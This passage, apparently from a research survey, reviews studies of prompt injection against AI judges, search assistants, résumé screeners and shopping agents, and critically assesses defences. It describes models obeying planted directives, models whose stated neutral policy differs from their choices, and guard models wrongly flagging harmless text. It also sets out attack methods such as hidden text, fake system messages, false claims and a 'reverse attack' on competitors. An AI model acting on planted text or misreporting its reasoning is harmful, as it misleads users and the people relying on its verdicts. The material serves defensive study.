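The fake system message is the most forceful of the three texts, but it worked less well than the note on 12 of the 14 decision models. This fits Ye and colleagues' argument that models resist injections mainly by recognising familiar attacks. The exception was Qwen3.5-4B, where the message reversed 42.8% of correct verdicts. The message imitates the markers in Qwen's chat format, so the model may have treated it as a real developer instruction.

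Some judges became more accurate when the worse answer contained a note. Haiku 5.5's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1%, apparently because it treated the note as a sign of a bad answer. Treating notes this way helps on this test because only the worse answer ever had one. If the better answer had a note, Haiku could reject it for the same reason. That might be a reasonable penalty for trying to cheat, but Haiku would no longer be judging the answer's quality.

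The low rates for the best judges come from three fixed texts and a single run, so they don't measure how those judges would perform against an attacker who tried many wordings.

Like the search agents, these judges were much easier to mislead with false evidence. In a separate test on 150 pairs, a fake reference to a book or a web page was added to the worse answer. Opus 5.5 changed 31% of its verdicts with the book reference and 27% with the web page reference, and GPT-5.6 with reasoning changed about 30% with either. Simply making the worse answer longer changed only 3% of their verdicts, so the extra length can't explain the effect.

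### Older judges and inflated success rates

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) report much higher success rates in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*. Their tests cover eight tasks, including translation, summarisation, programming, logic and mathematics. For each question, a small model wrote a deliberately poor answer, people checked that it was poor, and the source dataset supplied a good reference answer. The researchers then added an injection to the poor answer. The judge either scored that answer alone, typically from 1 to 10, or compared it with the reference answer, seeing the pair in both orders.

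Six of the attacks insert fixed text. They include a bare instruction, an override clause, a pretence that the judging is already complete and an imitation of the judge's reasoning. The sixth combines several of these techniques. It was the most effective of all the attacks on each of four judges in the translation task, with overall success rates of 94.6% when the judge scored one answer and 51.1% when it compared two.

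The first figure can count an attack as successful when the judge's score has not changed. Li and colleagues wanted to exclude cases where the added text improves the answer, so they subtract the change in the answer's quality from the change in its score. Any result above zero is a success. For translations, quality is an automatic measure, from 0 to 1, of how close the text is in meaning to the reference. Suppose the judge gives a translation 3 out of 10 both with and without the injection, and the added sentence lowers the measured quality from 0.50 to 0.45 because it has nothing to do with the reference. With scores divided by ten, the result is:

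(0.3 − 0.3) − (0.45 − 0.50) = 0.05

This counts as a successful attack, even though the judge ignored the injected instruction. Injected text will often make a translation less like the reference, so the 94.6% could include many such cases.

The figure for comparisons is the share of verdicts in which the judge fails to pick the reference answer, so it includes failures that would have happened without an attack. A judge that always picked the first answer would be wrong in one of the two orders and fail 50% of the time with no injection. A result of 51.1% could therefore reflect a strong attack, a poor judge or a mixture. On mathematics, the average rate was 6.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 60.0% for Mistral-7B, but some of that gap may be because Mistral is worse at recognising a correct solution.

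The same problem affects the comparison between tasks. Averaged over three attacks and four judges, the rate was about 70% or more for summaries of news articles and computer code, and about 30% for logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. Li and colleagues conclude that open-ended tasks are more vulnerable, which is plausible because a wrong sum is easier to identify than a weak summary. But judges might also disagree with the reference more often on summaries even without an attack.

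Comparing attacks on the same answers is more reliable, because the judge's ordinary errors are the same for each attack. In these comparisons, the combined attack did better than the others on translation, and imitation reasoning was the second most effective fixed text.

Li and colleagues also had one judge, OpenChat-3.5, choose among 2 to 10 summaries, and counted an attack as successful only when the judge picked the attacked summary. The success rate fell most when the number of summaries rose from two to three and generally stayed lower after that. This doesn't prove that a longer list protects a judge, because a judge choosing at random would show a similar pattern. Its chance of picking the attacked summary would fall from 50% with two summaries to 33% with three and 10% with ten.

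### The judge's own prompt

A developer's instructions to a judge also affect the outcome. Li and colleagues collected nine widely used prompt templates and divided them into six parts, such as the judge's role, the criteria and the format of the verdict. Only one template, from the Arena-Hard benchmark, includes an instruction for the judge to work out its own answer before reading the others.

Li and colleagues found that a judge's robustness depended heavily on which of the nine templates it used, even though all nine are clear and well structured. They then searched for a better template by changing one part at a time and keeping the version that performed best. The resulting template withstood several attacks better than the existing ones.

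An attack success rate therefore depends on both the model and its prompt. Subramanian gave every judge the same warning about claims inside the answers, and the low rates for Claude and GPT might not hold without it.

Most of the judges Li and colleagues tested are also older models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, though they tested GPT-5 too. Reasoning models had no consistent advantage in that study, but the two in Subramanian's test were the most robust of the generative judges.

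Fixed texts had only a limited effect on PAI-Judge, a commercial service from Alibaba Cloud, but machine-optimised answers with long suffixes raised its scores substantially.

### What a wrong verdict costs

Developers use LLM judges to compare models, filter training data and provide the reward signal in training. In a comparison, even a moderate ASR can change the winner. Suppose chatbot A gives the better answer to 60 of 100 prompts and chatbot B to the other 40, and the judge gets every verdict right. B's developer then adds the note to all of B's answers. At the rates Subramanian found, with Jev as the judge, 14 of A's wins would go to B, putting B ahead by 54 to 46. With Mercury-Decide, B would win by 69 to 31. With Opus 5.5, A would probably keep all 60.

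The effects could last longer if the judge is used in training. A model rewarded by a vulnerable judge might produce a note like this by chance, receive a high score and learn to add one to every answer, even if no one planned an attack. Subramanian recommends measuring how well a decision model resists injections before letting it judge text from users or from an optimisation process.

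## What happens to product and job-candidate recommendations?

An instruction to recommend a product can help or harm that product, depending on the model. In one experiment, the same instruction raised the share of replies that put a pair of earbuds in the top two from 17% to 40% with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, but cut it from 54% to 8% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Companies and job applicants already plant such text, but its effects are much less well documented than its use.

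### Early tests on live search assistants

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) introduced the term *preference manipulation attacks* for text that makes a model favour one third-party product over its competitors. They tested two commercial search assistants, Microsoft's Bing Copilot and Perplexity, by publishing 50 web pages for invented cameras, books and news outlets, adding instructions to some of the pages, and asking the assistants for recommendations.

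Bing recommended an invented camera 34.0% of the time without a directive and 59.4% with one. The rate for real cameras from established brands stayed at 57.9%, which is possible because Bing could recommend several cameras in one reply. In a test with only invented cameras, Bing compared two and always recommended both when neither page contained a directive. When one page did, Bing was 2.5 times as likely to recommend that page's camera as the other. That camera's rate could not rise above 100%, so the gap came entirely from a drop in the other camera's rate.

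The pages were too obscure for an ordinary search to find, so the researchers told the assistants to look on their website. They acknowledge that real users are unlikely to do this. In a smaller test that avoided this problem, the researchers put a directive in a footnote on their laboratory's GitHub page and asked for information about the laboratory without mentioning GitHub. Three models on Perplexity read the page in 23 replies, and all 23 repeated the claim that GitHub was the most reliable source.

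Nestaas and colleagues also tested plugins, outside services that a chatbot can call. GPT-4 was two to eight times as likely to select a news plugin with a manipulated description as a competing one. In some cases, the plugin's selection rate rose from 0% to over 90%. Ordinary praise in the description was not enough. The researchers say that wildly exaggerated claims worked without an explicit instruction, but the example they print contains both a false accusation that all the other providers committed serious crimes and an instruction about which plugin to use. It therefore can't show which of the two changed the model's choice.

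Sellers may all end up worse off if they all add directives. With four competing products, a seller usually gained by adding a directive when others had done so, but the products as a group lost recommendations as directives became common. Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything when the options contained several directives.

These results come from older systems. Microsoft changed Bing after the researchers reported the problem in March 2024, and newer models have replaced the ones they tested. The search agents that Chen and colleagues tested in 2026 almost never followed instructions in the unseen parts of a page.

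### What companies have tried

Some businesses now try to influence assistants' recommendations. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that a 60-day review of links in email traffic had found 50 distinct prompts written for this purpose, from 31 companies. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Any website owner can make such links with free tools.

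The prompts typically sit behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opens the reader's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and also to remember the company as a trusted source. Many assistants keep notes about a user between conversations, so a saved note could affect a product comparison weeks later.

The text arrives as the user's own message, although the user didn't write it, so a model that gives user instructions priority over text from web pages would have no obvious basis for discounting it. This is not option injection, because the text isn't inside a candidate.

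Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure their effects. It didn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note or how many recommendations changed. It did report that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its story of a finance chief who commits millions of dollars on a biased recommendation is hypothetical.

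### Hidden text in résumés

In *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI* (2025), Akdemir and Levy, who work at the job site Indeed, found directives in real résumés on the site. In every case, the applicant had hidden the directive from human recruiters in very small white text. Of the 13 examples printed in the paper, 11 contain an override clause.

They then tested ten texts of their own on five OpenAI models. Each model read a résumé and a list of the employer's criteria, and rated the evidence for each criterion from 0 (none) to 4. They inserted three copies of the text being tested between the applicant's work experience and education. They tried each combination of text and model with 24 arrangements of the prompt, for a total of 1,200 experiments.

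The success rate is the percentage of experiments in which an attack caused a statistically significant fall in the share of criteria rated 0. It was 52.1% for GPT-4.1-mini, 48.7% for GPT-4.1-nano, 20.8% for o3-mini, 9.6% for GPT-4.1 and 0.8% for o4-mini. These averages include prompts with defences. When the prompt had no warning about injections, between 30% and 54% of attacks succeeded, depending on the prompt's layout. The best combination of warnings and markers around the résumé stopped all ten attack texts on every model except GPT-4.1-nano.

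The success rate depended on the wording here too. The most effective text claimed that the chief executive had already chosen the candidate, and it succeeded in 46.7% of experiments. A plain override clause followed by praise, which is closest to what real applicants write, succeeded in 16.7%, and an appeal on behalf of a children's charity succeeded in 8.3%.

A low success rate doesn't prove that a model was unaffected. Each experiment covered only 485 criteria, and in the larger dataset about a third of criteria normally received a 0. If the researchers corrected for all 1,200 experiments, an experiment would count as a success only if the share of zeros fell by at least roughly 11 percentage points. Smaller effects would count as failures, even though they could still matter to an employer.

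The study also can't show whether hidden text gets anyone an interview. The model rated each résumé alone, in the pointwise format. A higher rating on a few criteria might move an applicant past many others or none.

### Shopping agents

A shopping agent can turn a bad recommendation into a purchase. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested an agent that used Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a system of signed records for purchases by software. When a product description contained a directive, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials. In six of them, the ranking clearly contradicted what the user had asked for, such as a particular brand. In the other four, the product partly matched the request, so the directive's effect is less certain.

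*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) reports a larger test on the same protocol. Instructions to alter the shopping cart succeeded 56% of the time. A false claim that the cheaper product had been discontinued and that a more expensive one was its successor succeeded 73.3% of the time. In the second case, the cart still passed every check, because the signatures confirm only what the agent bought, not its reasons for choosing it.

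Those two rates come from different models, so they do not by themselves show that false claims work better than commands. The 56% for commands is from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on which the false claim succeeded only 23.3% of the time. The 73.3% for the false claim is from its successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The 56% also covers several kinds of tampering, such as raising a price or adding an item that nobody requested, not just choices between products. Both rates are for wordings that the researchers had refined against the undefended agent.

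The false claim worked at least some of the time on all 17 Google models that Louck and colleagues tested, but one model from another developer accepted it only 1.2% of the time. The researchers conclude that developers can probably train models to resist such claims.

Agents can choose badly without any attack. In the simulated market in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), models acting for customers strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a better offer. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites experiments in which changes to price, rating, product order and short persuasive texts caused large shifts in agents' choices. If a product does better after someone adds a command to its description, that is therefore weak evidence that the agent obeyed the command, unless the researchers also tested an edit without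 one.

### When a directive backfires

Paeng (2026), in *The Injection Paradox*, compared both kinds of edit. He gave models 40 Korean-language documents about wireless earbuds from nine brands and asked for the two best products. The target was the Edifier NeoBuds Pro 3, a little-known product with good specifications. Four of the documents were about it, and he altered one of those four, a blog review. Without the documents, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 never recommended these earbuds in 100 attempts each, so any recommendation of them probably depended on the documents.

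The directive appeared in three places in the review and made it about 10% longer. In another version, the review had no directive but included emotional praise, claims to be up to date and a false claim to authority. A third version added the directive, a sensational opening and enough extra material to triple the review's length. Paeng also replaced the review with a review of another brand's earbuds, which the models never recommended.

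The table shows the percentage of trials in which each model put the target in its top two. Each figure is based on 100 trials for GPT-4o-mini and Haiku, and on 50 for Sonnet and Opus.

| Model | Original documents | Praise, no directive | Directive only | Directive and other changes | Review replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17 | 24 | 40 | 67 | Not reported |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 37 | 12 | 48 | Not reported |
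| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 | 70 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54 | 66 | 8 | 0 | 28 |

The directive made GPT-4o-mini more likely to recommend the product, made no clear difference with Haiku, and made Sonnet and Opus less likely to recommend it. The drop for Opus is much too large to be chance, but the drop for Sonnet is less certain (p = 0.031 before correcting for the number of comparisons). Praise without a directive raised Sonnet's recommendation rate from 26% to 70%, far above its rate with the directive.

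The contrast also holds for a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, whose rate rose from 24% to 82% when the review contained the directive and was also three times as long. Length alone doesn't explain why the Claude models' rates fell, because replacing the review with a longer text made from two other Edifier reviews raised them slightly.

Nothing in the replies would alert a user, because Sonnet and Opus never refused to answer and filled the empty places with better-known products from Apple, Samsung and Sony.

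### Does the penalty spread to clean documents?

Paeng argues that one tampered document makes the model distrust the whole brand, including its three clean documents. The replaced review can test this, because if the model only ignores the tampered review, the target brand should do about as well as it does when that review is missing.

Sonnet's results fit this simpler explanation, since its rate was 8% both with the directive and with the review replaced. The rate fell further to 2% in the combined version, but that is a difference of three replies in 50, which could easily be chance.

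The paper compares Opus's rate of 28% with the review replaced to its rate of 0% in the combined version. The combined version contained several other changes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the directive. Praise by itself did not lower the rate, but exaggerated praise next to a command might look more suspicious than either would alone.

The directive-only version is a cleaner comparison. Opus recommended the target in 4 of 50 trials with the directive and in 14 of 50 with the review replaced (p ≈ 0.02 by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts). When the review had the directive and was three times as long, Opus recommended the target in 7 of 50 trials, and the difference from 14 of 50 has a p-value of about 0.14. There is some evidence that the penalty spreads in Opus, but it is much weaker than it would seem from the 0% figure.

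The model may be avoiding the product, or even just the name, rather than penalizing the Edifier brand. All four documents were about the same product, which the directive named, and Paeng acknowledges that a response to keywords would explain the results equally well. A test with a second Edifier product would help separate these explanations.

The effect seems limited to the product whose document contains the directive. When the directive was in a document about Apple's earbuds, Edifier's recommendation rate did not change significantly in any of the three Claude models, so the models were not treating all the documents as unreliable.

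Recommendations of the other products fell less. In the combined version, Opus's recommendation rate fell from 76% to 42% for Apple's earbuds and from 34% to 20% for Samsung's, though the second fall could be chance. Sonnet's changes were not significant for either product, and Haiku recommended all three products more often. Apple had eight documents and Samsung had seven, compared with Edifier's four. The extra documents may have protected them, but both brands are also far better known.

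### Is the training method responsible?

Paeng attributes the difference between the companies' models to safety training. Anthropic uses Constitutional AI, which trains a model with feedback based on written principles, while Paeng associates OpenAI's models with reinforcement learning from human ratings. In this explanation, Claude learns to treat a directive in a document as a safety violation and then avoids the product the directive promotes.

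The experiment didn't isolate the training method. The two companies' models also differ in size, training data and much else. Haiku doesn't show the effect, even though Anthropic trained it with the same method. Testing the idea properly would require two versions of one model that differ only in safety training.

In Subramanian's test of LLM judges, Haiku 5.5 also seemed to judge a text less favorably because it contained a directive. That made it more accurate there, but in the earbuds experiment the same tendency worked against a good product.

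### Warnings, examples and step-by-step reasoning

Paeng tried seven changes to the prompt with the directive-only version of the review. These are the target's top-two rates, in per cent:

| Addition to the prompt | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 |
| General warning about advertising and manipulation | 12 | 2 |
| Specific warning about directives | 20 | 6 |
| Specific warning and a list of product criteria | 34 | 6 |
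| List of product criteria only | 36 | 22 |
| Example of ignoring a directive but trusting clean documents | 0 | 2 |
| Free step-by-step reasoning | 6 | 0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning with a required check for injections | 4 | 0 |

None of these restored the original rates of 54% and 26%, and the paper counts them all as failures. That standard is too strict, because the original rates include the benefit of a favourable review that the model now has good reason to disregard. Without that review, the rates were 28% for Opus and 8% for Sonnet, and the list of criteria produced higher rates for both models.

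The criteria were noise cancellation, battery life, audio codec, water resistance and price. These earbuds compare well on specifications, so the criteria may have worked by changing the question rather than by countering the directive. Paeng does not report a run with the criteria and the original documents. Such a run would show how much the criteria help when there is no directive to counter.

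The example used another brand to show that the model should ignore a document containing a directive and judge that brand's clean documents normally. This was the behaviour the researcher wanted, but the target still almost disappeared from the results.

The most surprising results are in the last row, where Opus and Sonnet identified the injection in every trial. In 96% of trials, they also wrote that they would ignore it and neither promote nor penalise the product. Yet Opus put the product in its top two in only 4% of trials, and Sonnet never did. In one trial, Opus described the tampered review accurately, called the Edifier earbuds a good product, and said the injection would neither help nor hurt them, but recommended Apple's and Samsung's earbuds instead.

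One such trial is weak evidence, because a fair comparison could also favour Apple and Samsung. The overall rate is harder to explain, because the product should have appeared in about 28% of replies even if Opus had discarded the tampered review. When Paeng asked for step-by-step reasoning about the original documents, the product appeared in 72%. But that prompt did not require a check for injections, so part of the gap may come from the check.

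In the satellite question from *OI-Bench*, a model worked out the right answer and then obeyed the directive. Here the model identified the directive and stated the right policy, but the directive still affected its choice, this time in the opposite direction. In both cases, someone who read only the model's reasoning would expect a different answer from the one it gave.

### The reverse attack

If a directive can harm the product it promotes, a seller could use one against a competitor. Paeng calls this a reverse attack. The attacker plants an instruction in a page about the rival's product, telling the model to recommend that product. A model like Opus 4.6 treats the instruction as manipulation and recommends something else. The rival appears to have cheated, although it didn't write the instruction.

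The attacker may not need access to the rival's website, because the tampered document in the experiment was a blog review, and anyone can publish one. But a new tampered review leaves the rival's existing reviews intact, so it hurts the rival only if it makes the model distrust those too. The replaced-review figures are the best guide to this case, since they show the product's results with and without a tampered fourth document. Opus's rate was 28% without it and 8% with it, while Sonnet's was 8% both times.

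The attacker would also have to know which model the shoppers use, because on GPT-4o-mini the same text would have more than doubled the rival's recommendations. The planted page must also appear in the search results, which the experiment did not test because the model was given all 40 documents.

Paeng presents the reverse attack only as a technical possibility, and none of the studies described here reports a real case. The prompts Microsoft collected were promotional. Microsoft's example of "competitor sabotage" is an imagined freelancer whose assistant keeps recommending one invoicing service, which is ordinary self-promotion. A real reverse attack might be hard to recognise because it would look like clumsy advertising by the victim.

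Nestaas and colleagues demonstrated a more direct form of sabotage, in which the model obeys a planted instruction. On one invented news page, they put an instruction for Bing to cite only a different outlet. It worked at most 25% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for instructions that promoted the page they were on. In 80% of the successful cases, Bing didn't mention the page containing the instruction, so a user would have had no clue to where it came from.

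Direct sabotage works only if the model follows directives, and the reverse attack works only if the model penalizes them. A model is safe from both only if directives have no effect on its choice. For résumés, Akdemir and Levy chose to make hidden text ineffective rather than reject the applicants who submitted it, partly because a third-party tool might have added it without the applicant's permission.

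## Do warnings, filters and text cleaning stop the injection?

Developers can clean a candidate's text, delete suspicious sentences or warn the deciding model. Each measure stops some injections but not all, and attackers who know which defence they face can usually get past it. In one benchmark of injections on web pages, removing hidden text cut the attack success rate from 24.9% to 13.1%, but about half of the attacks that got past the defences used visible commands.

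### One listing, five defences

Suppose a shopping assistant compares 20 kettles, and one seller's listing reads like this:

> Steel kettle, 1.7 litres, boils in four minutes. Do not immerse the base in water. Winner of the 2026 National Kettle Award. [a visible sentence telling the assistant to choose this kettle] [the same sentence in text that shoppers can't see]

The award doesn't exist, but the sentence about the base is honest advice to the buyer. The table shows what each of five defences would probably do to this listing on its own.

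| Defence | Hidden directive | Visible directive | False award | Advice about the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning markup and characters | Removes it | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Deleting instruction-like sentences | Removes it if the wording is recognisable | Removes it if the wording is recognisable | Keeps it | May remove it |
| Paraphrasing | May soften it | May soften it | Keeps it in new words | Keeps it in new words |
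| Marking the listing as data | Labels it | Labels it | Labels it | Labels it |
| Warning the model | Leaves it for the model to ignore | Leaves it for the model to ignore | Keeps it | Keeps it |

If all five worked well, one after another, the assistant would read something like this:

> [start of seller's text] This steel kettle holds 1.7 litres and boils in four minutes. It won the 2026 National Kettle Award. [end of seller's text]

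Both directives and the safety advice are gone, but the award is still there. It doesn't look suspicious, because product descriptions often mention awards. The developer would need to check an outside source to find out that it is false.

### Cleaning markup and characters

A web page can contain text that visitors never see. The author can hide it with style settings, place it beyond the edge of the screen, or put it in the image descriptions (alt text) and ARIA labels that screen readers use. A sanitiser deletes text from places like these. A normaliser removes zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen, and converts many unusual characters to their ordinary equivalents.

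In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) tested both on 6,200 pages in the style of social media, using four open-weight models that answered questions from the pages. The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of queries in which the model followed an injected instruction.

| Where the injection is | No cleaning | Sanitiser | Normaliser | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | 34.0 | 12.3 | 33.1 | 5.0 |
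| Off-screen text | 30.1 | 9.8 | 29.3 | 4.6 |
| Image descriptions | 27.8 | 11.1 | 27.0 | 4.8 |
| ARIA labels | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 5.1 |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2 | 23.0 | 7.8 | 4.2 |
| Average | 24.9 | 13.1 | 21.3 | 4.7 |

The sanitiser and the normaliser stop different attacks, so a system needs both. Guo and Wei don't give an ASR for the two together without other defences. If the two together only matched the better one in each row, their average ASR would be about 10%. The drop to 4.7% probably came from another defence included in the last column, which made the model cite a retrieved passage for every sentence of its answer. A ranker that replies with a single letter has no sentences to support, so it can't use that defence in the same form.

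About half of the pages were visible variants, whose text a sanitiser should keep. This may explain why the attack success rate for hidden text fell only to 12.3%. Of the attacks that still worked after the defences, 49% were commands in visible text. Qian and colleagues' ranking injections are also ordinary visible text, so cleaning the markup would leave them intact.

The prompt in every condition included a warning not to follow instructions in the retrieved text, so the 24.9% rate was measured with that warning in place. The models were older ones, though, such as Llama 3 and Mistral-7B.

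Cleaning the text has little effect on speed or search quality, so there is little reason to leave it out, even though it isn't enough on its own. The sanitiser added 3.1% to the response time and the normaliser less than 0.5%. With both, the search-quality score nDCG@10 fell from 0.598 to 0.589.

### Finding and deleting instructions

A detector reads each candidate and estimates whether it contains an injection. The system can reject the whole candidate or delete only the suspicious part. Rejection is risky when candidates compete, because a seller could get a competitor's product removed by posting a review of it that contains an injection. This would be a more reliable version of Paeng's reverse attack, because it wouldn't depend on which model made the final choice.

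Two recent systems delete the suspicious part instead. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) uses one language model to strip instructions from text before another reads it. An attacker can address the filter and tell it that the instruction is clean data. Handwritten attacks of this kind succeeded less than 1% of the time. The researchers wrote only a few such prompts and picked one at random for each case, so they did not test an attacker who learns from failed attempts.

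*MINE* (2026) tests a method that removes passages that don't seem relevant to the question. It also tests an attack designed with full knowledge of that method, which places two on-topic injections at opposite ends of a document. The attack succeeded 4.8% of the time on one set of questions and 23.2% on another. Relevance is a weak clue in a product comparison, because an instruction to choose a certain kettle is clearly relevant to a question about kettles.

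Some developers use a guard model, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, but most guard models look for harmful content. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that run commands on a computer. In a set of cases with a high attack success rate, guard models reduced the rate only from 58.2% to about 44%, even though the injections asked for harmful actions such as leaking passwords. An instruction to choose a particular kettle would look less harmful to a guard model.

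Liou and colleagues also tested a guard model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, but had it answer the *OI-Bench* questions itself. Its ASR was 34.1%, compared with 18.3% for the ordinary Qwen3-8B, and its accuracy without an injection was ten points lower. Because the model was trained to classify unsafe content, its performance on these questions is weak evidence of how well it would screen text for another model.

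### Honest text that contains instructions

The best passage for the query "how to descale a kettle" may consist almost entirely of instructions, so a filter that deletes commands would delete the answer. A useful filter has to distinguish instructions for the reader from instructions for the model, which current detectors often fail to do.

*Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that a full set of defences wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless texts. Most of the wrongly flagged texts contained language that resembles instructions, as in technical documentation that describes commands. If a filter had the same error rate on 20 honest kettle listings, and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.943²⁰, or about 69%. The errors would also be unfair to listings with detailed safety advice, which would be more likely to lose text than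 vague ones.

Words typical of injections seem to trigger false alarms in some guard models. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the guard model Granite wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from 0% to 3.5%, while LLaDA-Guard made no errors.

Making a detector less sensitive doesn't necessarily solve the problem of false alarms. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found that no type of detector could perform well overall without a false-alarm rate well above 10% on difficult harmless texts from outside sources. The strongest detector often gave its wrong answers near-certain scores, so a stricter threshold would not have removed them. Training on more examples of harmless text nearly eliminated false alarms on similar examples but helped much less with the outside texts.

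The results are better when a capable model makes the judgment. In tests on phishing websites, *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) found that stronger injection defences did not materially harm judgments of legitimate sites, provided the underlying model could tell malicious instructions from the harmless oddities of unfamiliar sites.

### Paraphrasing

A developer can have a second model rewrite each candidate instead of deleting sentences from it. Rewriting should break up machine-optimised strings, which depend on exact wording. It may also turn a command into a plain description, but a faithful paraphrase will keep the command.

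*PARSE* (Pai, 2026) tested paraphrasing and several other defences on 122 professional documents, including company filings, federal rules and medical abstracts. For each document, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a task and an injection that imitated the document's style. Claude Haiku 4.5 then carried out the task. The injections resemble a seller's instruction written in the style of an ordinary product description, although the tasks did not involve choosing among options. The results are percentages.

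| Defence | ASR | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 91.8 |
| Paraphrasing | 24.6 | 82.8 |
| Marking the document as data | 18.9 | 92.6 |
| Repeating the request after the document | 18.9 | 91.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 18.9 | 64.8 |
| PARSE | 15.6 | 86.9 |

Paraphrasing reduced successful attacks from 31 to 30, whereas in Pai's earlier tests on artificial documents it had cut the attack success rate by 55–84%. Paraphrasing also removed useful information. One company filing gave exact sales figures and the amount of growth that came from acquisitions, which the paraphrase reduced to "substantial revenue growth". In a product comparison, it could similarly remove the capacity or price needed to choose between products.

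Llama Guard 4's lower ASR is misleading because the filter also blocked so much legitimate work, cutting the share of completed tasks by 29%. Blocking 29% of documents at random would have lowered the ASR to about 18%, slightly below the rate with Llama Guard.

PARSE, Pai's own system, tries to avoid the problems of simple paraphrasing in several steps:

1. A model identifies the document's subject area and scores how much of the text directs the reader to do something.
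2. If the score is low, the document gets a simple paraphrase and skips the remaining steps.
3. Otherwise, a model labels each sentence, estimates how likely it is to be an injection and lists the facts in the document.
4. Another model rewrites the suspicious sentences but must keep all the listed facts.
5. A final check looks for missing facts and, if necessary, sends the document back once for another rewrite.

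Telling the model the subject area seems to help it avoid flagging legitimate instructions. Legitimate sentences with words such as "shall" or "must" had an average suspicion score of 0.022 out of 1, almost the same as other legitimate sentences. Injected sentences averaged 0.406, but only 42% of them reached the 0.6 needed for heavy rewriting.

PARSE had the lowest attack success rate, but its advantage is uncertain. Pai compared the outcome of each task with and without a defence. The published p-value of 0.014 implies that PARSE stopped 19 attacks that had worked without a defence and let through 7 that had failed. Since PARSE made the outcome worse on those 7 tasks, its lead of four tasks over simple marking could easily be due to chance. Its improvement over no defence is also not statistically significant after a correction for testing seven conditions.

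An informed attacker could exploit two weaknesses in the design. First, 59% of the documents got only the simple paraphrase, which had no clear benefit in Pai's tests, and an attacker could write an injection mild enough to get the same treatment. Second, PARSE protects anything it records as a fact, so if it recorded the kettle's false award, it would keep it. Pai acknowledges both weaknesses but did not test either.

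### Marking candidate text as data

Marking leaves the candidate's words unchanged. The developer puts delimiters around the text, or inserts a special marker throughout it, and tells the model that marked text is only material to judge. A related method, often called sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.

Neither method discards information, and in Pai's tests both reduced the attack success rate by about a quarter with almost no effect on ordinary work. The reduction could still be partly due to chance, since the p-value for marking implies that marking stopped 12 attacks that had succeeded without it and let through 4 that had failed.

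A model may not always respect the markers, because a text's style can outweigh its tags, as Ye and colleagues found.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested two defences, marking and repetition, on agents that use software tools. The attack success rate was as low as 1% with a standard set of injections, but it rose above 95% for both defences when the researchers searched for injections that would defeat them. One successful injection described the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's own task, so repeating the user's request did not help.

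A directive in a candidate can use the same approach. For example, criteria hijacking leaves the ranking task in place, so repeating the request to find the most relevant passage wouldn't contradict it.

### Warning the deciding model

The simplest defence is to warn the model in the prompt to ignore manipulation. Liou and colleagues wrote several warnings (five according to the main text, but only four appear in the appendix) and tested them against the directive with the highest ASR. They chose one that tells the model to treat the prompt as potentially adversarial, disregard bait options and give the best-supported answer.

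Their results for this warning conflict. These are the ASRs for Qwen3-8B, in per cent:

| Where the result appears | Test | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | *OI-Bench* | 18.3 | 31.3 |
| Main comparison | ToolE | 13.0 | 25.8 |
| Main comparison | HelpSteer2 | 17.8 | 18.8 |
| Appendix | MMLU | 10.8 | 10.1 |
| Appendix | LogiQA | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| Appendix | HellaSwag | 13.3 | 11.1 |

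In the main comparison, the warning makes the model much more vulnerable on *OI-Bench* and ToolE. In the appendix, the same warning helps slightly on all three parts of *OI-Bench*. It also helps Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.2 on all three parts, by about one to three points.

The paper doesn't explain the conflict. Even without a warning, the two sets of results differ, averaging 10.3% in the appendix and 18.3% in the main comparison. The main comparison used 652 questions that the researchers had kept out of the training data for other defences, but that alone wouldn't explain why the warning's effect reversed. Neither result is reliable until someone repeats the test.

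If the increase is real, the warning may have led the model to treat correct answers as unreliable. Liou and colleagues note that a warning may make the model pick the injected option less often but abandon more correct answers. Accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 73.3% to 74.4% with the warning, so any such effect would have to depend on the presence of a directive.

The wording of a warning also matters. In the appendix, a warning that the question might contain misleading or tricky options raised the attack success rate in eight of nine comparisons.

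Warnings worked much better for the command-running agents in *INFUSE*. In cases with a high attack success rate, stronger instructions in the prompt reduced that rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, although they made some models worse at their ordinary tasks. Nguyen and colleagues used injections that called for actions unrelated to the user's task, such as sending a private key to a stranger. When the task is to choose an option, following an injected directive produces the kind of reply the model has to give anyway, so a warning may be less help in recognising the directive.

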